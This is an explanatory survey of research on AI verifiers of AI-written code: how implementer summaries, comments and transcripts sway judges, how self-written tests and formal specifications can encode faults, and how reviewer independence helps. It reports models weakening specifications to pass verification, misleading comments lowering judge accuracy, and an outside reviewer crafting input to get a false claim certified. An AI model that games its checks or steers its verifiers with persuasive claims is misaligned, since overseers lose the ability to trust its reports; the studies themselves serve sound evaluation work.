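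Moon and colleagues also added comments that described the program's purpose inaccurately. GPT-4o then accepted only 59.8% of the correct Java solutions, down from 86.5%, and recognised more of the incorrect ones. They did not test honest summaries of code based on a misreading of the specification. Such a summary contradicts the specification but agrees with the code, so the code seems to confirm it, whereas an inaccurate comment on a correct program contradicts both.

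Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding helped somewhat. For Gemini 2.0 Flash in Python, the "correct code" comment then lowered recognition of incorrect solutions by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But accuracy on uncommented code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

These models are several generations old, so the effect sizes are mostly of historical interest. Shahriar and colleagues cite work in which recent models had become resistant to adversarial comments inside code, but their own experiment shows that text outside the code still affects newer models.

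*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested twelve cues placed in the judge's prompt, including claims of authority and a label presenting one answer as a refined version. The judges chose between a good and a bad answer to a coding task. Several cues made the judges more likely to choose the answer the cue favoured, which raised accuracy when that answer was the good one and lowered it when it was not. Two of the judges were open Qwen models, but a GPT-based judge was also affected, and its accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the prompt contained distracting material.

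A verifier of real work usually sees one program rather than a pair, and the implementer nearly always presents it as finished. If the implementer's summary makes verifiers more likely to accept a program, it would raise accuracy on correct programs and lower it on faulty ones. Overall accuracy could then improve because most of the programs were correct, even though the verifier was catching fewer errors. Studies therefore have to report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

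### The full transcript against the patch alone

A transcript contains far more of the implementer's prose than a summary does, but it also contains the commands the implementer ran and their results. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a project that trains open coding agents and verifiers, measured what a verifier gains from the transcript. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict whether an agent had solved a task, then trained other versions with parts of the input removed.

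| What the verifier read | Correct predictions | Tasks for which it picked a correct patch from 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full transcript | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Transcript without the agent's written thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

The transcript helped the verifier both predict whether an attempt would succeed and choose among attempts. Without the agent's thoughts, the verifier predicted success little better than it did from the patch alone, but it kept most of its advantage in choosing. The thoughts may therefore have helped mainly with predicting the success of single attempts, while the actions and results helped more with choosing among them.

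The project also examined a failed attempt that the verifier had scored as correct. The two passages with the highest attention (a measure of how strongly a model weights each part of its input) were the agent's statements that its fix worked and that it had handled edge cases. One example cannot establish that those statements caused the mistake, but it is consistent with the verifier deferring to the agent. Unlike a general-purpose model given only a prompt, this verifier had been trained on many successful and failed runs, so it had a chance to learn how often such statements are true.

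A more recent experiment, reported in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. It always gave the reviewer the issue, which serves as the specification here, and varied the other evidence. Most of the agents' faulty patches omitted something the issue required. In one case, a patch was supposed to make a database lookup reject values other than true and false. The agent added a check and a test, but the program still accepted 1 because Python treats it as equal to true.

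Patches alone made such errors hard to see. A small LLaMA model accepted all nine patches with real omissions in a set of 32 runs, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defective patches. The full transcript gave none of the six reviewers the best balance between catching defects and accepting good patches, and one Qwen model caught only 17% of the omissions with it. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly small gains when a model chooses among three complete runs. With one coding agent, the share of solved tasks rose from 75.47% to 75.85%, although a perfect choice would have reached 82.20%. With another, it rose from 72.60% to 74.30%, against a possible 80.60%. The study did not compare full runs with patches alone.

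A verifier may still need the record of what the agent did. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, showed verifiers the same agent runs in full and in shortened forms. When part of a run appeared only as a delegated task and its returned result, 30.9% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong or unusable. Across all the shortened forms, restoring the missing record fixed 85.5% of the failures. The runs involved general tool use, and the verifiers judged questions such as whether a step was correct or a run was safe, which often concern what the agent did. An omission from a patch is different, because the transcript contains no trace of a case the agent never thought of.

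### The case for showing the summary

If summaries can sway a verifier and full transcripts add little, that is a reason to withhold the implementer's prose, but a summary can also help the verifier in at least three ways.

**The summary explains intent.** The diff shows that the service looks up keys by session, but not whether the implementer did this on purpose. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026), a study of 80,000 pull requests, found that developers value statements of purpose and explanations of the code because these preserve the reasons for a change. This evidence is about human readers, and it concerns recording a project's history as much as detecting errors. The study also found that stating what kind of feedback the author wants was the best predictor of acceptance. Such requests may make reviews more useful or may steer the reviewer's judgment, and the correlation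 doesn't show which.

A verifier that has the specification can also use the implementer's stated intent to find misreadings. If the implementer writes "the retry key belongs to the session", the verifier can compare that sentence with the second rule and find the misreading without opening the code. So a summary that hides an error from a verifier without the specification could reveal it to one that has both texts. This works only if the summary states the interpretation explicitly, which "retries are deduplicated" does not. Xu and colleagues found that agents' reports often leave out such details. None of the experiments described so far measures how often a verifier catches misreadings this way.

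**A summary points the verifier to risky places.** The best evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who removed part of the logic from 15 correct patches and told the reviewers what was missing. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 53% to 100%, and the small LLaMA model's from 7% to 100%. An empty section with the same heading did not have this effect, so the reviewers were responding to the content. In a related test, the agents' own reports revealed 19 of the 24 omissions the researchers had introduced, so an honest implementer can sometimes tell the verifier where to look.

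The reviewers in the first test received pointers that the researchers knew were correct. On real patches, Guo and colleagues gave them an organised list of requirements, changes and possible omissions that nobody had checked. GPT-4.1 then caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. Giving the reviewers results from the official tests improved both rates for five of the six, and two classified all 122 remaining patches correctly. This improvement is an upper limit because the same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, but it suggests that a pointer helps most when the verifier can check it.

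**A summary can expose a contradiction.** A mismatch between the summary and the code can come from a slip or from a false claim about the work, but it does not show which side is wrong. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked ten announcements of code fixes in a system they run and could not confirm four of them at the stated place. They later found the relevant code in all four cases, and two of the announcements had named the wrong file. Ten claims from one system cannot show how common this is, but a verifier that rejected code over every mismatch would sometimes reject it because of an error in the summary.

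A verifier can use contradictions safely if it treats each claim as something to check and not as evidence. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built such a system for personal-assistant tasks. One model reads the record of the run and the final state of the environment and proposes claims. A separate step compares each claim with its source, and only confirmed claims can support a verdict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system reached an F1 of 0.96 on human-labelled criteria. A judge that read only the agent's response scored 0.65. A judge that could inspect both the record and the final state scored 0.52, so access to the evidence was not enough to ensure accurate verdicts. The systems differed in more than their inputs, so the scores do not isolate the effect of reading the agent's response.

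*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies a similar idea to command-line tasks. Its verifier extracts claims from completed runs, turns them into checks and executes them. On 445 runs, it was more accurate than the strongest score-only verifier in the comparison. In one case, the benchmark had marked a program as correct although it violated the stated acceptance condition, and the verifier kept a working counterexample.

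A verifier that confirms every claim in the summary still has to check the code against the specification, including any rules the summary omits.

### No experiment separates the two texts

No published experiment appears to vary separately whether verifiers see the specification and whether they see the implementer's summary. Such an experiment would have the same model judge the same programs under four conditions: with the specification only, the summary only, both, or neither. It would also need to include programs whose implementer misread the specification and summarized the work honestly, not just programs with seeded faults.

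Existing studies only partly show how an implementer's summary sways a verifier that also has the specification. Guo and colleagues always supplied the issue, and Moon and colleagues always supplied the task description, so neither study can show how much the specification protects a verifier from a persuasive claim. Shahriar and colleagues varied the surrounding text, but their models had no specification and the text was not a summary written by the implementer. *R2E-Gym* removed the whole transcript or the agent's thoughts, but not its final report alone.

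Experiments show that irrelevant text can change a model's verdict on unchanged code. They do not show how often an ordinary completion report makes a verifier with the full specification approve a program it would otherwise have rejected, or helps it catch an error it would otherwise have missed. If a verifier had the summary and both payment rules and still approved the session-keyed lookup, we couldn't tell whether the summary had swayed it or it would have missed the error anyway.

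## Tests and formal specifications written by the implementer

Besides reading, a verifier can run the implementer's tests or use a tool that checks a mathematical proof about the code, and a persuasive summary will not change either result. But a test compares the program with an expected result, and a proof compares it with a formal specification, which states the requirements in a machine-readable language. If the implementer wrote the expected result or the formal specification, the machine checks P against Ŝ, the implementer's reading of S.

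*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, classifies oracles by the source of their authority, such as the specification, the implementation or an earlier version of the program. In 65 of the studies, a language model wrote the oracle and some other mechanism applied it, usually by executing an assertion (a line in a test that states what must be true). Executing an assertion is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the asserted value is right.

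### How a test comes to require the fault

Suppose an agent writes tests for the payment service by reading the session-keyed code.

1. It chooses an input. A customer pays 40 euros with key k1, logs in again and resends the payment with the same key.
2. It needs an expected result, so it follows the code. The lookup finds no k1 under the new session, and the service creates a second transaction.
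3. It writes the assertion "two transactions exist".
4. It runs the test. The program creates two transactions, so the test passes.
5. Later, somebody corrects the lookup. The service now creates one transaction and the test fails, which makes the correction look like the error.

The test used a good input and would have exposed the fault if its expected result had come from the second payment rule. Instead, the agent saw the double charge at step 2 and recorded it as a requirement, which makes the test a false oracle.

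The usual ways of judging tests do not reveal this. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that researchers typically judge test generators by whether the tests pass and whether they cover (execute) the changed lines of code. The test above does both. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage of faulty code poorly predicts whether the tests will find the fault.

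Older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop take expected results from the code itself, so that developers notice when a later change alters what the program does. This works well if the code was right to begin with. Tools based on language models often start from the code too. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 such approaches to writing oracles, and 75% of them put the program under test in the prompt.

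### Tests from the code and tests from the description

Some early systems did not show the code to the test writer. AgentCoder divided development among specialised agents, and its test designer worked from the task description. CodeT also generated its tests from the description alone and used them to choose among many candidate programs.

CodeT chooses a program by dual execution agreement, which runs every candidate program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a group's score is the number of tests it passes times the square root of the number of programs in it. Suppose ten correct tests for the payment service include two that log in again. Nine programs store keys by session, so they fail those two tests and pass the other eight, and their group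 scores 8 × 3 = 24. One correct program passes all ten tests and scores 10 × 1 = 10. The method chooses the group that misread the specification because it contains more programs, even though every test is correct.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. They gave eleven models five prompts for the same short Python tasks, taken from three benchmarks. They counted a test as correct if it passed on a correct program, then checked how many faulty programs the correct tests caught. The figures below are averages over the three benchmarks.

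| What the model saw | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Description only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 35.5% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 38.1% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 23.3% |

Adding the description to faulty code raised the share of faulty programs caught from 23.3% to 38.1%, close to the result for the description alone. But it did nothing for the correctness of the tests. More than half of them still failed on a correct program, so a verifier that used them would raise many false alarms. (The results for one model, Llama 3, are identical under the two faulty-code prompts, which looks like a copying error, but leaving it out would not change this comparison.)

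Huang and colleagues also used 41 faults from real Python projects, the only tasks out of nearly a thousand for which the models wrote any correct tests. The models' tests caught 7.1% of these faults when the prompt contained the faulty code and 13.5% when it contained the corrected code. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are out of date.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used newer models and a better measure. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real faults with their fixes, and asked eleven models to write tests from the faulty version and from the fixed one. They then ran every test on both versions. A test that passes only on the faulty version asserts the faulty behaviour, and a test that passes only on the fixed version exposes the fault.

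One of the methods should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned "false" when it compared "abc" stored as one type with "abc" stored as another, and a model that read this code wrote a test requiring "false".

Of the tests written from the faulty code, 3.84% asserted the faulty behavior and 2.98% exposed the fault, compared with 0.46% and 8.51% of the tests written from the fixed code. A real test writer doesn't have the fixed code, so the second pair of figures only shows how much the fault had worsened the tests. The percentages are low because most tests never exercise the fault. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code, so even many passing tests from an implementer may provide very little evidence of whether the code is correct.

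Models that wrote more tests exposing the fault when given fixed code also tended to write more tests asserting the faulty behavior when given faulty code. The correlation was 0.90 for counts of tests and 0.72 for shares. A model that is good at working out what code does will probably do so whether or not the code is correct.

Zhao and colleagues then had each model write a docstring (a short description of what the method should do) from the faulty code and the class around it. They compared four prompts for writing the tests.

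| What the test writer saw | Tests asserting the fault | Tests exposing the fault | Methods whose fault at least one test exposed (of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code only | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45.5 |
| Docstring and faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% | 51.9 |
| Docstring only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73.3 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55.5 |

Giving the model a docstring alongside the code made little difference, but giving it the docstring instead of the code helped considerably. Even when the model had only the method's signature and its surroundings, its tests exposed the fault in more methods than when it could read the faulty code.

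In Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a description beside the faulty code improved detection, probably because the description was the original task and contained information the code lacked. Zhao and colleagues' models had to guess the requirement from faulty code. None of the four prompts in that study included an original written requirement, so it doesn't show how much one would have helped.

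### Tests from the description can also be wrong

A model that writes tests without seeing any code has to work out every expected result itself, and it makes mistakes. Taherkhani and colleagues report that only 35% to 51% of one model's tests were valid on a difficult benchmark, and 54% to 73% of another model's were valid on a second benchmark.

Valid tests can also be too easy to pass. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write 50 tests for each programming-contest problem from its description, then ran the valid tests on wrong solutions that people had submitted. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions, and they caught every known wrong solution for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily. The study used open models from 2024 and early 2025, so current agents may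 do better.

A test written from the description can also be a false oracle if it requires more than the description does. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives sorting as an example. The output must be in order and contain the same items as the input, and the input must stay unchanged. If two records have the same sorting key, a test that checks for a particular order between them adds an unstated requirement.

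### A sorting program that returns nothing

A proof covers every input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. A proof is therefore a much stronger check of whether P satisfies a given statement, but it does not show whether the statement was the right one.

In the verification language Dafny, a contract contains preconditions and postconditions. A precondition limits the inputs that the program has to handle, and a postcondition says what must be true of the output. Suppose the requirement is "sort this list", and the implementer writes one postcondition:

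> For any two positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, then the item at i is no greater than the item at j.

This is a correct definition of increasing order. Three possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 2] show what it leaves out:

| Output | Does it meet the postcondition? | Is it the sorted list? |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 3, 2] | No, because 3 comes before 2 | No |
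| [] | Yes, because there are no two positions to compare | No |

The program described earlier that always returns an empty list therefore meets this contract, whatever the input. The contract is vacuously true of an empty list, meaning that it holds only because the list has no items for it to apply to. The proof for this program fails if the contract has a second postcondition, that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

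Dafny could not have detected the omission, because its check does not include the words "sort this list". Tools of this kind turn the code and the contract into logical formulas, then use a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) to check whether any permitted input could break the contract. If none could, the tool accepts the program.

The tool proves P ⊨ F, where F is the formal specification. Unless F requires everything S requires, this proof doesn't show that P satisfies S. For the payment service, an implementer with the session misreading might write an F that says "if this session has already used the key, return the stored transaction". The session-keyed lookup satisfies that F, so the proof would be valid. If F instead requires more than S does, the tool will reject some correct programs.

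### What "verified" meant in three studies

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what Dafny had proved about generated programs. They rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes a solution in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 short programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results.

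Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the output was correct. The system's prompt included examples with expected results, but Dafny treated these as assumptions. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the accompanying specification file. On two harder sets of problems, about a tenth had any postcondition, and 2.7% and 2.3% had one that referred to a definition in that file.

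The 1.9% figure understates the share of useful proofs because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to the specification file. One that does refer to it can also be trivial, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. The 94.7% figure is easier to interpret because a program without a postcondition has no proof about its output. The system's example prompt also lacked a postcondition, so the model roughly followed its example. The 99.1% figure would mislead a reader who took "verified" to mean "correct".

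Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any component that lacks such a reference. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.82% failed on another. In their example of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification file accepts any result that is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes. The failure rates do not show how many specifications were at fault, because a mistake in the tools or the hidden tests could also cause a failure.

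In a second study, *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the specifications directly. They gave four models 400 plain-English requirements, 100 each for C, Java, Rust and Python. For each requirement, the model wrote a formal specification and then the code, and the usual verification tool for that language checked the code against the specification. Separately, an automatic procedure compared the specification with a list of obligations that people had written and the models never saw.

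On average, 71% of the programs verified, but only about 44% both verified and had a specification that covered every obligation. So nearly four in ten verified programs had a specification that left out at least one obligation. For the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, about 85% of programs verified and about 60% met both conditions. Some of the apparent omissions may not be real, because the procedure gives no credit for a specification it can't interpret.

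Letting a model repair code that fails verification does little to fix an incomplete specification, because the repair step changes only the code. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number whose specifications also covered the full requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

More complete specifications can also make verification harder. When Kimi-K2.7-Code wrote more complete specifications for the Rust problems, the share of obligations covered rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. A team tracking only verified programs would think the results had got worse. In training, a model rewarded for verified code can learn to weaken the specification. Amster and colleagues cite a system called AlphaVerus that guards against this by trying to write trivial programs that satisfy each specification.

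The third study, *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), tested specifications by running them. It asked models to write formal specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects an input and output. These programs were run on official test cases and on cases that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every check for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models at the time did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and they often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

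One example from Agarwal and colleagues is a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list. The faulty specification requires that the returned position contain the number, but not that it be the first. For the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it accepts position 3 (counting from zero), though the correct answer is 1. They also asked a language model to judge the specifications, and the model missed 26% of the failures that running the specifications had caught.

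### claimcheck: describing the contract without seeing the requirement

One way to check F against S is to give a model both and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues argue that the requirement then gives the answer away. A model that has just read "sort a list" expects the contract to describe sorting, and may read the missing condition into it. Their tool, claimcheck, divides the job between two model calls:

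1. The first model receives the formal specification and any context needed to understand it, but not the requirement. It describes in plain English what the specification guarantees.
2. The second model receives that description and the requirement, but not the formal specification. It decides whether they express the same guarantee, and names the difference if they do not.

In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The contract defines the result as everything from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. For [7, 8, 9], the requirement gives [8, 9] and the contract gives [7, 8]. The first model correctly reported that the result contains all elements except the last, although the contract included the method's name, remove_front, which could have misled it. The second model compared this report with the requirement and rejected the contract.

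The first model's description is a summary of behaviour. Such a summary was useless earlier, when a verifier compared it with the code it described, but here it is compared with the requirement. If the payment service's formal contract contained the session misreading, an accurate description would mention the session, which would conflict with the second rule, that the key belongs to the user.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal specification. The 362 Dafny pairs concern small programs, and the rest are mathematical statements in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which are languages for machine-checked proofs. They created most of the mismatches by deliberately changing one side of a correct pair. They also rewrote about a third of the specifications without changing the meaning, so that a judge could not do well just by noticing an edit.

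They compared claimcheck with a single call that showed the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the requirement and the formal specification together. Because claimcheck's judge also gets a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch, they ran a second version of the single call with that list. The table gives macro recall, the average of the share of matching pairs that the judge accepts and the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects.

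| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Single call with the list | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal specification | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

claimcheck did best in every language, and giving its judge the formal specification as well made it worse. Most of its advantage over the single call with the list came from accepting more of the matching pairs. It rejected slightly more of the mismatched Dafny contracts (94.5% against 92.3%), but fewer of the mismatched Lean statements (88.4% against 95.9%), and up to 3.3 points fewer in the other two languages. For someone who mainly wants to catch wrong specifications, claimcheck was therefore better than the single call with the list only in Dafny, and worse in the other three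 languages.

The best evidence for withholding the requirement comes from a test in which Amster and colleagues varied only whether the first model could see it. When it could, claimcheck's macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of mismatched pairs that claimcheck rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while it accepted at least as many matching pairs. This is what one would expect if the first model had started to describe the behavior in the requirement instead of the behavior in the specification.

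The benefit of the two steps also depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges in the version where the judge also sees the formal specification. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its single call, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 6.2 to 27.5. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored above 91% with a single call and ended within a point of its single call with the list. A strong judge may therefore not need the extra step, though nobody has tried the better version of claimcheck with that judge.

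Earlier results for the same idea are mixed. Clover, the source of the Dafny programs, also had a model describe a contract without seeing the original description. It accepted all 60 correct programs and rejected 40% to 70% of each kind of incorrect program, but did not compare this method with a judge that saw both texts. Mathesis made that comparison on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. The judge that saw both texts had an F1 of 0.85, against 0.65 for the method that used a blind description.

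The Mathesis result matters because its statements came from models trying to translate correctly, which is closer to what an implementer does than deliberately changing a finished specification. Mathesis used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, so its result doesn't refute claimcheck. But claimcheck's mismatches were often easy to spot. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of them asserted the opposite of the correct statement. All of claimcheck's specifications were also short enough to take in at once, and a contract for a real payment service would be much longer.

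### What independent reviewers found in a project built on proofs

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for programs that check solvers' answers. If a solver reports that no attack on a system exists, there is no example to inspect, so the solver has to supply a proof and a separate checker has to confirm it. A human decides what to build and reviews the formal specifications, but nobody reviews the code. The project disregards an agent's evidence about its own work. A different agent reruns all the checks from a clean copy and often adds its own counterexample.

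In three cases, the agents' own checks had passed and an outside check found a serious problem.

In the first case, the agents wrote a formal model of how Verus, a verification tool, turns programs into solver queries. They also wrote a validator that compared real queries with the model. The model failed four of the six independent reviews it went through before the project froze it, although the validator had reported complete success every time. The reviewers had looked for specific counterexamples. In the fourth round, one of them found a crafted name that two parts of the system read differently, and used it to get a false claim validated and certified.

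The second case was a parser, the component that reads a question and turns it into a form the checker can use. A reviewer deliberately introduced 18 small faults into it, and the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of those 15 could have made the checker accept false claims. One of the three swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The project added 101 tests, which now catch all 18 faults.

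In the third case, the proofs covered the checking of an answer but not the code that printed the verdict. An altered version that printed "verified" whenever it rejected an answer still passed formal verification. Philipp then extended the proofs to cover how the program reaches its printed verdict, and all 23 deliberate changes of this kind now fail verification.

All three examples come from one project and were reported by the person who ran it. Philipp did not vary what the reviewers could see, so the cases don't show whether the reviewers succeeded because they had not written the code, because they were looking for counterexamples, or because they used different methods from the original tests. Philipp also can't tell whether the agents made honest mistakes or found ways to satisfy the checks.

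Once a specification has passed review, the project's tools block the implementing agents from editing it. This stops an agent from weakening the specification to make its code verify, but Philipp says that the project could still freeze a wrong specification. To reduce that risk, a reviewing agent wrote 615 small logic programs and checked that one of the formal specifications gave the same answers as an existing solver. The answers matched for all 615, but this comparison would not reveal a mistake shared by the solver and the specification.

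## Reviewing in a fresh context, with and without the specification

Philipp's reviewers were independent of the implementing agents in more than one way. Independence covers several conditions, and a verifier can meet one without the others.

### Independence in standards for critical software

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes a standard for verification and validation, Std 1012. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defines independence by three parameters:

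- **Technical independence** means that the people who verify the software took no part in developing it. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They also use their own tools, or test shared ones for errors that could hide errors in the software.
- **Managerial independence** means that a separate organisation is responsible for the verification. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and it can report its findings without the developers' approval.
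- **Financial independence** means that the developers do not control the verification budget, so they cannot cut a check short by spending its money elsewhere.

IEEE (2025) published the current edition, which also covers hardware and whole systems.

None of these definitions limits what verifiers may read, but the 2004 edition treats some material as weaker evidence. For reused software that lacks the usual documents, it lists substitute checks with their advantages and drawbacks. It counts running the software on a wide range of inputs as independent analysis, but describes a review of the developer's test results and notebook as "not a totally independent analysis". It also warns that verifiers from the developers' own organisation may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error.

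Independence has a drawback in these standards too. In the arrangement that IEEE calls integrated, the verifiers work alongside the developers and review unfinished work, so the developers get feedback sooner but the verifiers lose some technical independence.

DO-178C, the guidance for software in aircraft, asks for more independence as the possible harm grows. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain that each level reflects the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines an objective "with independence" as one that someone other than the item's producer must verify. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, gives these counts:

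| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B but requires independence for twelve more, so most of its added strictness concerns who does the checking.

Independent checking does not make up for bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, so a team that follows it could correctly implement dangerous requirements.

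### The same kinds of independence for agents

Sion and April adapt the three parameters to coding agents. They divide technical independence into context independence and model independence. Context independence means that the verifier has not seen the implementer's conversation, reasoning or summary. Model independence, which the next section discusses, means that the verifier is a different model. Managerial independence means that the implementer's loop does not start, configure or stop the verifier. Sion and April replace financial independence with incentive independence, which means that the verifier's objective does not depend on the implementer's success. A verifier rewarded whenever the checks pass would have the same incentive as the implementer.

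A fresh context does not guarantee any of these kinds of independence. Suppose the implementer of the payment service starts a new session with the prompt "Check that a repeated key within a session returns the original transaction." The new session contains none of the old conversation, but its prompt contains Ŝ, the implementer's reading of the rules. The verifier also lacks managerial independence, because the implementer chose what it should examine.

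The code and its tests also reflect the implementer's interpretation of the specification (Ŝ), so a verifier that reads them is never entirely free of that interpretation.

### Two separate choices

Whoever sets up a verifier decides whether it works outside the implementer's session and whether it has the specification. Advice to "use a fresh session" often settles only the first of these choices. The two together give four combinations:

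| | With the specification | Without the specification |
|---|---|---|
| **In the implementer's session** | Can find slips, misreadings and omissions, but the reasoning behind Ŝ is in view | Has mainly Ŝ to check against, so it can find slips but is likely to repeat misreadings |
| **In a fresh context** | Can find slips, misreadings and omissions without having seen the reasoning behind Ŝ | Can find crashes, contradictions within the code and common security flaws, but has to guess what S requires |

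A reviewer in the implementer's session can go back to the second payment rule, under which the retry key belongs to the user. But the history also contains the implementer's conclusion that the key belongs to the session, and the reviewer may check the code against that instead. If compaction has removed the second rule, the conclusion may be the only statement left about what the key belongs to.

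A verifier that starts in a fresh context with both rules from the specification can compare them directly with the lookup in the code. If it sees only the code, it does not share the implementer's misunderstanding, but it also lacks the specification text that would correct that misunderstanding.

### Four reviews of the same 30 artifacts

Song Tae-Eun's *Cross-Context Review* is the most direct comparison of these arrangements. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce ten pieces of Python code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each of the 30 artifacts contained five planted errors, one of each type: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, a mismatch with the intended environment, something readers could misinterpret, and an important omission. This made 150 errors in total.

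The same model then reviewed every artifact under four conditions, three times each. The table gives averages over the runs. The row for a single same-session review leaves out one run whose records Song could not verify.

| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1, all artifacts | F1, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Production session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
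| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Production session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31.9% |

Every condition found less than a third of the planted errors. The artifact-only reviewer had the highest F1 because it raised fewer false alarms than the single same-session reviewer, although it found slightly fewer errors. The artifact-only reviewer found 40% of the errors that Song rated critical, and the single same-session reviewer found 32%. The single same-session reviewer found more of both the major and the minor errors. Song did not test these differences for significance.

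The second same-session review could see the first review's findings, yet it had lower precision and recall. Asking the same session to look again seems to have added more noise than useful findings.

Fresh reviewers scored lower when they were shown the original request. They found 13% of the omissions with it and 19% without it. This may seem surprising, because the request is the nearest thing in this experiment to a specification, and a reviewer that knows what the user wanted should be better at noticing what is missing.

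The planted errors probably explain part of this. One piece of code meant to count Korean business days treated Saturdays as working days. One script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. A reviewer can find both errors from general knowledge, so seeing the request would help little. None of the published examples resembles the session-keyed lookup, which is wrong only because it breaks a particular rule. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of a detailed specification.

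### Why version 2 withdrew a claim

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* claimed that a fresh session shown only the artifact beat all three alternatives, and that the ranking of the four conditions held in every run. But Song tested significance only on the first run, and the ranking changed in the other two. In the first run, the artifact-only reviewer had an F1 of 37.2%, against 25.7% for a single same-session review. In the second, it scored 25.0%, behind the single same-session review at 28.6%. In the third, it scored 23.7%, and the reviewer with the original request came first with 26.9%.

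Song also found a problem with the records of the third run of single same-session reviews. The experiment kept no raw model output, and the session that controlled the experiment copied the findings into structured files. For this run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song could not confirm that a reviewer had produced them, and Version 2 leaves the run out.

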